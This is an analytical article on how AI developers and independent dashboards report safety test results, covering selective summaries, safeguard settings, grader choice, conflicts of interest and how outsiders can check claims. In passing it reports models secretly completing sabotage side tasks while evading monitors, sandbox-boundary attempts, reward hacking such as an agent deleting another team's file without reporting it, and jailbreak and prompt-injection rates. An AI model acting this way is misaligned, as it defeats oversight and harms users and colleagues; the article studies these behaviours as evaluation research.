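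But several of the most useful results for Opus 5.5 are in the summary for Haiku 5.5, where Anthropic uses Opus as a comparison:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Which summary gives the Opus figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an attempt to cross a sandbox boundary | 1.5% | not given | Opus 5.5 |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 81.0% | 84.3% | Haiku 5.5 |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 79.5% | 82.6% | Haiku 5.5 |
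| Attacks with hidden instructions that succeed within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 7.1% | Haiku 5.5 |
| Secret side tasks completed when the monitor can't see the model's reasoning | 49% | 6% | Haiku 5.5 |

The last row comes from a test in which the model does an assigned job while secretly carrying out a harmful task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and an automated monitor tries to catch it. In the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports only that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning, the step-by-step thinking it writes out before acting. Anthropic adds that its monitors read the reasoning in practice too, which is a sensible reason to emphasise that result. But a customer who read only the Opus summary would miss the 49%, which is important because it shows how heavily the reassuring result depends on the monitor being able to read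 the reasoning.

Summaries can also omit the context readers need to understand a result. Under "Agentic Coding", the summary for Claude Fable 5.1 compares success rates "across both scenarios" without explaining what the scenarios were. The results are for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. The Sonnet and Haiku summaries are better because Anthropic gives the system card section number for many results, so readers can find the full version quickly.

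OpenAI's short and long accounts of GPT-6 Astra differ in a similar way. The short safety overview claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In the longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It asks readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. OpenAI added this fuller account of the limitations six days after publishing the card.

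### The developer chooses the test

Leaving a result out of a summary is a small part of the selection problem. The developer also decides which tests to run, how to set up the model, who marks the answers and when to publish. These choices can give a misleading picture even if every number is accurate and the developer doesn't intend to mislead.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for disallowed content, so the test no longer showed much about progress. The company replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic.

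Choosing conversations that older models got wrong also gives newer ones an advantage. A new model that fails just as often as the old one overall, but on different requests, will look better on a set made up of the old model's failures. Some of the improvement on such a test may therefore come from how OpenAI built it, and readers cannot tell how much without seeing results on conversations that were not selected this way.

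The set-up can even decide whether a new model looks better or worse than the last one. Anthropic tests whether Claude acknowledges other points of view when it answers a political question. It runs the test through its API with no added instructions, and again on claude.ai, its consumer website, where standing instructions tell the model to be even-handed:

| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
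| API | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 is worse than its predecessor in the first setting and better in the second. Anthropic published both rows, but it could have published either one alone without stating anything false. OpenAI faced a related choice in the GPT-5.6 card and showed scores at different levels of reasoning effort (how much thinking the model does before answering) instead of picking one.

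Developers also choose the grader. Another Claude model grades Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. On ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model under test judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw. This is a weak check, because Pombal and colleagues found that models favour their own answers. On ExploitGym, though, this bias would probably make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution.

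### Results before and after safeguards

The most important choice of settings is whether to leave the safeguards on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish results from both before and after applying safeguards.

Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with the model if the protections failed, for example because an attacker found a new jailbreak, retrained the model to stop refusing, or stole a copy of it. Tests with safeguards show whether the protections work, including against people trying to defeat them. Either result can mislead without the other. A model that does well with safeguards might be safe only because it is too weak to do much harm, in which case the same protections could be inadequate for its successor. If a developer publishes only a high refusal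 rate, readers can't tell how bad a failure would be.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that were current at the time. They first measured knowledge of dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger the models' filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model helped:

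| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o combined a lot of knowledge with weak refusals. The first column alone makes the two OpenAI models look equally worrying, and the second alone makes o1 look as safe as Gemini, although o1 has far more knowledge that an attacker could use if its refusals failed. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute for the test they wanted, which only a developer or someone it trusts can run.

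Companies usually reported safety results from either before or after safeguards were applied, or reported neither. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic published only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google published only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

Those models are now old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish more. But "without safeguards" can mean at least two things. A reader needs to know which of these a developer tested:

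| Version tested | What it helps to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse | What an attacker could do if every protection failed | Anthropic's tests of a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| The released model, without separate filters | Whether the model itself refuses | OpenAI's tests for disallowed content |
| The full product | Whether the protections work together | Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with its additional safeguards on |

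OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without "system-level safeguards", such as classifiers. The model can still refuse, so the results aren't pre-safeguard results in Bowen and colleagues' sense, and they don't describe the finished product either. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests probably also ran without system-level safeguards, because OpenAI credited the improvement to new training techniques for the model itself and described its classifiers separately.

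OpenAI (2026) says that some third-party cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, and that the results do not reflect how its models ordinarily behave in public use. *OpenAI's Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure to the OECD, reports that red-teamers for GPT-4o received versions with safeguards at different stages of completion.

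Anthropic reports results with and without additional safeguards for one risk. Without them, an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 while it was operating a computer, and two succeeded (0.07%). The success rate was the same with the safeguards on. Because so few attempts had succeeded without the safeguards, the test could show almost nothing about whether they help.

A comparison would be far more useful for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It has added automated filters to block that help. The case for releasing the models depends on these filters, but the three models' summaries describe them without giving a success rate.

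### Releases with no published results

Developers release many models without publishing anything about their safety. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them. For nine models, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

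Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a reader can't connect that statement to a result for any particular model.

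SemiAnalysis also didn't count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions, which lowers the percentage for companies that release many variants. The total includes 116 research models and 741 models intended for products. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

The rule is defensible because a smaller version of a model can behave quite differently from the original, but developers elsewhere also apply conclusions about one model to another. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 falls below its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy largely because Opus 5.5 does and Sonnet is less capable on most tests. It also published results specific to Sonnet, so the model would have passed SemiAnalysis's test. The report gives no comparable figure for American companies. The Indian Express says only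 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some major launches, so it is unclear how they would do if someone counted every release since 2021.

Chinese companies may test their models privately, so the count doesn't show that they skip safety testing. Others test these models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a regularly updated programme that a Chinese state research institute has run since April 2024. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's sample. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no agent security results of its own, then tested whether attackers could hijack the model through instructions in emails, calendar events and documents.

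SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding about the most capable models is harder to attribute to counting rules. The firm also points out that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish assessments of the risks posed by a model's capabilities.

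### What the law requires developers to publish

California and the European Union require some disclosure, though the public gets less than the authorities do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this kind or substantially modify an existing one. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

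Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send a full model report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its evaluations, so officials can look at actual answers as well as scores. Companies have to publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken their safeguards.

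## What do independent dashboards measure, and do they agree?

Independent dashboards give outsiders an alternative to developers' own summaries. Most focus on either testing models or grading what companies have published. A test can show how often attacks on a model succeed, but not whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release. Report card graders try to find that out from policies and other documents.

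### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan sorts its measurements into nine risk areas. The four catastrophic risks are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five, which it calls general risks, are security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias.

The reward-hacking test belongs to the loss-of-control category. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using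 and finished without filing a report.

Cheating such as deleting a colleague's file may be a warning sign of worse behavior, though it is far from catastrophic itself. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, cites research that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

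The chemical and biological tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. They cover 54 models each, compared with 20 for reward hacking. These are the results for three models that Gray Swan added in November, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
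| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Each safeguard figure is the chance of a break within one attempt, but a real attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 1.4% would become 19% after 15 attempts (1 − 0.986¹⁵), and 5.7% would become 59%. The true figures are probably lower, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. But the safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure, as iAfrica reports.

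Gray Swan's test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the chemical one, which gives the rate for a single attempt.

The company also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking, and it uses the attacks they discover in its own tests. In the contest that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants broke at least one model. Attempts succeeded most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

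Anyone can reuse the tracker's charts and the data behind them under an open licence, so readers can redraw a ranking or combine the results differently. But they can't check whether a particular answer was marked correctly, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

Combining the results would also be hard because the tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Much of the difference between the models' averages could come from which tests Gray Swan had run. The tracker's front page avoids this problem by showing results for individual benchmarks without an overall score.

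### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its index on 1 December, the same day as the tracker, and the index does give each model one score. Artificial Analysis deliberately limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as cyber-attacks, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. By contrast, harmful manipulation makes up a quarter of the headline grade in the Systemic Risk Index.

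Artificial Analysis adapted four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and added its own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, describes a set of just over 1,010 harmful requests written by experts, 500 of which are public. The requests cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Each has a harmless counterpart, so the test can catch a model that refuses everything on the subject. A panel of models grades the answers against criteria written for each request.

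Scale AI and Artificial Analysis turn these pairs into rankings in different ways. Scale AI ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and gives the rate of mistaken refusals in brackets. Artificial Analysis combines the two in what it calls a refusal-weighted mean, so that refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. A simple version would be:

S = wR + (1 − w)C

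R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the percentage of harmless ones that it answers, and w is a weight above one half. In this invented example, refusals count for two-thirds of the score:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (R) | Harmless requests answered (C) | Combined score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 91.7 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 86.7 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |

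Ranking by refusals alone would put Model C first, although it is useless, while the combined score puts it last. The order of A and B also changes, but it is harder to say which order is right. A bank choosing a customer-service model would probably prefer A, while someone worried only about weapons might reasonably prefer B.

The index also tests open-weight models differently from proprietary ones. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so any filters the developers have added can improve the results. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model to misuse it is unlikely to add a filter. But it means that a gap between an open model and a closed one partly reflects any filters on the closed model. A company that planned to run an open model behind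 its own filters would need a different test.

### HELM Safety after two years

HELM Safety, by contrast, uses public test items. Kaiyom and colleagues built it from five existing benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It has since grown from 24 models to 81. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a page on one of the five benchmarks, draws on version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety and provides 32,400 item-level scores, one for each of the 81 models on each of 400 harmful requests.

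The same page marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* also marks a second HELM Safety benchmark as saturated. That benchmark uses 450 prompts to check whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. HELM Safety is therefore still useful for spotting an unusually weak model, but a buyer can learn very little from a small lead near the top.

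Item-level results make it possible to study the test as well as the models. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

p = σ(θ − z)

In the formula, p is the probability that a model gives the right response to an item, θ is the model's overall standing on the test, and z is the item's difficulty. σ converts the difference θ − z into a probability, which is 50% when θ equals z and 88% when θ is 2 points higher. One of the 81 models responded to every HarmBench item in the same way, so the test was in effect too easy or too hard to measure it, and the formula can't give it a finite θ.

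Tests with the same name can also differ. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, whereas HELM Safety sends the same requests directly and uses a different classifier to grade the answers. A model could do very well on HELM's version and badly on the original without either result being wrong.

### Knowing how and agreeing to help

The dashboards so far mostly measure how models behave. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tracks what models can do in biology. Its best-known test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. That model is now well out of date, so its score mainly shows how early AI systems passed the experts on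 this test.

A high score on SecureBio's test suggests that a model could help virologists, but it also raises concerns about misuse. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, has used questions from the same test in its AI Dashboard, but it measures how often models refuse to answer them. A model that answered every question correctly would rank first on SecureBio's measure and last on the Center's.

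At its launch in late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's dashboard combined several such tests into a risk index, where lower scores are better. The tests included measures of whether a model lies under pressure, how overconfident it is, and how often it takes harmful actions in text-based adventure games. Separate indices cover capability, so readers must decide how much a model's ability should count against it. The slider on the Systemic Risk Index is also meant to leave that decision to readers.

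### Grading companies and their documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the best-known report card. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first, and no company got higher than a C+. The December 2025 edition used evidence up to early November and covered six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect evidence under a set of indicators, and the experts use it to grade each company in each domain.

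There is therefore no fixed rule for turning an indicator into a grade. One reviewer might credit a company for having a whistleblowing policy, while another might mark it down because the policy has gaps. Averaging several experts' grades reduces the effect of any one opinion, but it doesn't help much if they all share the same outlook. In December 2025, for example, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. A panel that thought such systems were far off might have graded more generously.

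The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is much more mechanical, with 100 indicators worth one point each. In the 2024 edition, a company could earn one of these points by disclosing the size of its training data. It had to give the size in suitable units, such as tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), to at least one significant figure, and separately for text, images and other kinds of data. The developer of a text-only model could earn the point with "about 4 trillion tokens of text" but not with "a very large amount of text". Companies can contest their scores before publication.

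This method makes it easy to see why a company gained or lost a point, but a high transparency score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. A developer earns the point for disclosing data size whether or not those 4 trillion tokens include instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A company that published alarming test results in full would score higher than one that published nothing, even if the second company's model was safer.

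*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and Anthropic 46. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The index scores transparency, so IBM's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it is safer than Anthropic.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which sounds like a collapse in openness. But the researchers had changed the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and had also brought in companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The newcomers can't explain the whole fall, because scores for companies in both editions dropped too:

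| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |

These companies may have become more secretive, or the new indicators may have been harder to satisfy. To find out, someone would have to compare the unchanged indicators, rather than the totals, for companies that appear in both editions.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope. It grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical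 limit on the risk they would tolerate or said clearly at what level of capability they would pause development.

A company can score well here with a framework it ignores, or badly because it hasn't written down the careful work its staff do. Still, a written commitment gives outsiders something to hold the company to.

### Where the rankings match

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI appear on most of these dashboards. The table also includes the leaderboard that the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026. It tests safeguards against universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

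| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Risk Index, overall (higher is safer) | 73.5 | 67.5 | 50.9 | 59.6 |
| Gray Swan, runs with cheating (lower is safer) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks found | None (Claude Fable 5) | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Hundreds (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Hundreds (Grok 4.5) |
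| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 14 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places on every measure except transparency, where Google comes between them. Because the groups behind the measures used different methods, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that these two companies were ahead of Google and xAI on what people currently test. It isn't evidence that either company is safe enough. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

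The two report cards from December 2025 can be compared over more companies, with less risk that a new model explains the difference:

| Company | *AI Safety Index* (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 35 |
| Google | 2.08 | 41 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 14 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 26 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated:

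ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/336, or 0.71. Without xAI, which is fourth on one list and last on the other, it would be 0.89. Seven companies are too few for a precise estimate, and some agreement is likely because the *AI Safety Index* also gives credit for sharing information.

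### Where they part

Some disagreements arise because the dashboards test different things. Two Google models did best on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. iAfrica reports that attackers got Gemini 4 Argon to follow hidden instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. On reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and even Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was well behind them. These results are compatible, because a model can be good at ignoring strangers' instructions and still cheat on its own user's task. A company that wants an agent to read incoming email should care most about prompt injection, while one that wants an agent to maintain its software has more reason to look at reward hacking.

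EuroSafeAI's older index, on human rights and similar subjects, barely separates the companies. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 76, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73, and Grok 4.20 71. All four got a B. The *AI Safety Index* of six months earlier put some of the same companies further apart, with a C+ for OpenAI and Ds for xAI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models may give decent answers about human rights even though the company publishes little about how it manages catastrophic risks.

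The choice of model version also causes disagreements, especially for Google. On the reward-hacking test, Google is behind xAI if the reader picks Gemini 3.8 Flash, but far ahead with Gemini 4 Neon or with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. Dashboards that give each company a single grade must choose a model for the reader or average over several. The Systemic Risk Index averages, and its figure for Google includes Gemma, an open-weight model that isn't Google's flagship.

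The Systemic Risk Index is also the only measure in the first table that puts xAI ahead of Google. It covers different models from FAR.AI's leaderboard and tests them less aggressively. For the index, Emmerson and colleagues reworded ordinary benchmark items and put them in job scenarios. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit ran 1,500 attacks against each model, built from jailbreak techniques that were already public. Grok may refuse plainly harmful requests fairly reliably but comply when someone uses a jailbreak. Different Grok versions could also explain the ranking, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

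Dashboards can appear to disagree because they score attacks differently. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gray Swan broke the chemical safeguards of the newer GPT-6.2 Sol in 2.3% of attempts. Gray Swan counts an attack as a break even if it works on one request and fails on the next, but FAR.AI does not. Both results could therefore be true of the same model, so they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards became worse.

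Different attacks can produce different numbers even under the same rule. In Anthropic's own summaries, hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 5.5 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, less than half the rate for the best model on Gray Swan's list. Anthropic may have used easier attacks or a more protected set-up, so the 1.0% doesn't establish that Opus would rank first on Gray Swan's list.

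### Who pays and who helped write the tests

Gray Swan built 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, and it ranks Nvidia's models on them. It also sells testing to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are, or could become, its customers. This may bias its rankings in their favor.

In reply, Gray Swan can point to its published independence policy and its launch assurances about funding and editorial control. It also invites readers to report errors and keeps a public changelog. These commitments address the most direct form of influence, a company paying for a good result or blocking a bad one. Outsiders have to take the funding claim on trust, but the results so far give no sign that Nvidia got special treatment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed hidden instructions within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, the worst result on the list, and was also the easiest model to break in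 the November contest.

But a partner can influence a ranking without anyone changing a score. It can suggest risks its own products handle well, or argue against including a test they do badly on. It may also learn enough about the private items to train its next model for them. Low scores for Nvidia's current models don't rule this out, since any benefit would show up in later models. One check would be to recalculate Nvidia's position using only the five benchmarks Gray Swan built without it, and to repeat this as new Nvidia models come out.

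According to the list of changes for 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own line of hardened models, so it appears to be testing a version of Nvidia's model that it helped to protect. If this version does much better than the original, the result will be useful to customers, but it will also advertise Gray Swan's product. The label at least lets readers see the connection. The same entry credits Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that Nvidia isn't the only developer to have contributed to the tests.

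Nvidia is also involved in the Artificial Analysis index. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies developed the list of risks that Artificial Analysis built into its index. The same list is part of Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that Nvidia released on the same day to help developers find weaknesses in their models and remove them through training. Artificial Analysis names more than 20 other supporters, several of which also develop models, including AI21, Naver and Reflection.

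The list has five broad areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. They match the five general risks on Gray Swan's tracker almost word for word, and Artificial Analysis names Gray Swan among its supporters. The two dashboards came out on the same day, and Nvidia was involved in both. If they agree that a model is safe, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that chose separately what to test, because a risk left out of the shared list could be missing from both.

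It is reasonable to involve developers because they know how their systems fail, and because a test that the industry accepts is more likely to affect what companies build. Artificial Analysis says its partners identified the chosen harms as the ones that concerned them most. But companies that sell AI to businesses may worry most about problems that would embarrass their customers, which aren't always the ones that would hurt the most people.

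Scale AI, whose FORTRESS test is part of the index, also has ties to developers. It sells them training data, and in 2025 Meta bought almost half of the company. Any ranking of Meta's models on a Scale AI test therefore deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia's results on Gray Swan's tracker. Half of FORTRESS is public, so someone with no stake in either company can rerun those 500 requests to help check the results.

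Nonprofits and universities have fewer customers to please, but they aren't entirely neutral. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so it isn't surprising that its index has a separate domain for existential safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, one of the companies whose models the center's dashboard compares. The report cards also use results from the dashboards that run tests. The July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* used HELM Safety scores and results from a Gray Swan competition as part of its evidence on current harms, so a mistake in either could have affected the grades.

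Similar doubts apply to the private testing that developers arrange before a release. Huo (2026) reports for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. An honest evaluator can still depend on a developer for early access to its models, which gives the developer some influence even when it doesn't pay the evaluator.

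## What lets an outsider check a safety claim?

An evaluator's independence matters less when outsiders can check its results for themselves. How far they get depends on what the evaluator or developer publishes. Suppose a developer's safety page states that "the model refuses 97% of harmful requests". An outsider could check this invented claim in five ways, each of which takes more effort than the one before:

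| Check | What the developer has to publish | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify exactly what the developer tested | Model version, settings, active safeguards and date | Any reader |
| Trace the number to its source | A link to the original document, with a page number | Any reader |
| Recompute it | The score for every item, and the scoring rule | A journalist with a spreadsheet |
| Rerun the test | The items, the test code and access to the same model | A specialist with a computing budget |
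| Challenge it and see a correction recorded | A way to report errors, and a history of changes | Anyone who finds a mistake, if the developer responds |

### Identifying what the developer tested

The same model name can refer to more than one version. In 2024, Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June and one in October. The June version came first in the original HELM Safety ranking, and Kaiyom and colleagues warned readers that the result did not apply to the October version.

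The settings used in a test can matter as much as the model's version. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that test reports state the model, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and budget, and describe the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task.

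Many published results omit details of how the model was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for more than 22,000 models from 31 reporting formats, covering AI evaluation in general and not just safety. All the records included the model's name, but 98% did not identify the service that ran it. With each format weighted equally, only 23% of records included the temperature setting.

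*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items, how the answers were marked and how uncertain the result is. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

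Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the checklist. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least some of the information. The reports often omitted different things. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None included a sample question or explained what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

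In the invented case, a careful reader might learn that the developer tested a March version of the model with its filters on, and that customers now use a June version. The 97% could be accurate for the version tested but wrong for the one in use. Even if the versions match, the reader has only learned which system the number describes. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar point about their checklist. It assesses the quality of the reporting and not of the test, so a developer could complete every line of it for a bad test.

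### Tracing the number to its source

Dashboards often take numbers from a developer's summary of a system card, and qualifications can be lost at each step. Suppose the public claim is that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, and the figure comes from page 41 of the system card, where the developer reports that the model "fully or partly refused 194 of 200 requests about weapons". The public claim covers all harmful requests, although the developer only tested requests about weapons, and it doesn't mention that partial refusals count.

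Any reader with a link and a page number can find this out in a few minutes. Without the page number, they might have to search a very long document for a figure that appears several times. On the Systemic Risk Index, each test in an expanded row links to its original source. Readers can use that link to find out what the test measures, but to see the marks behind a company's score they have to go to the project's public data.

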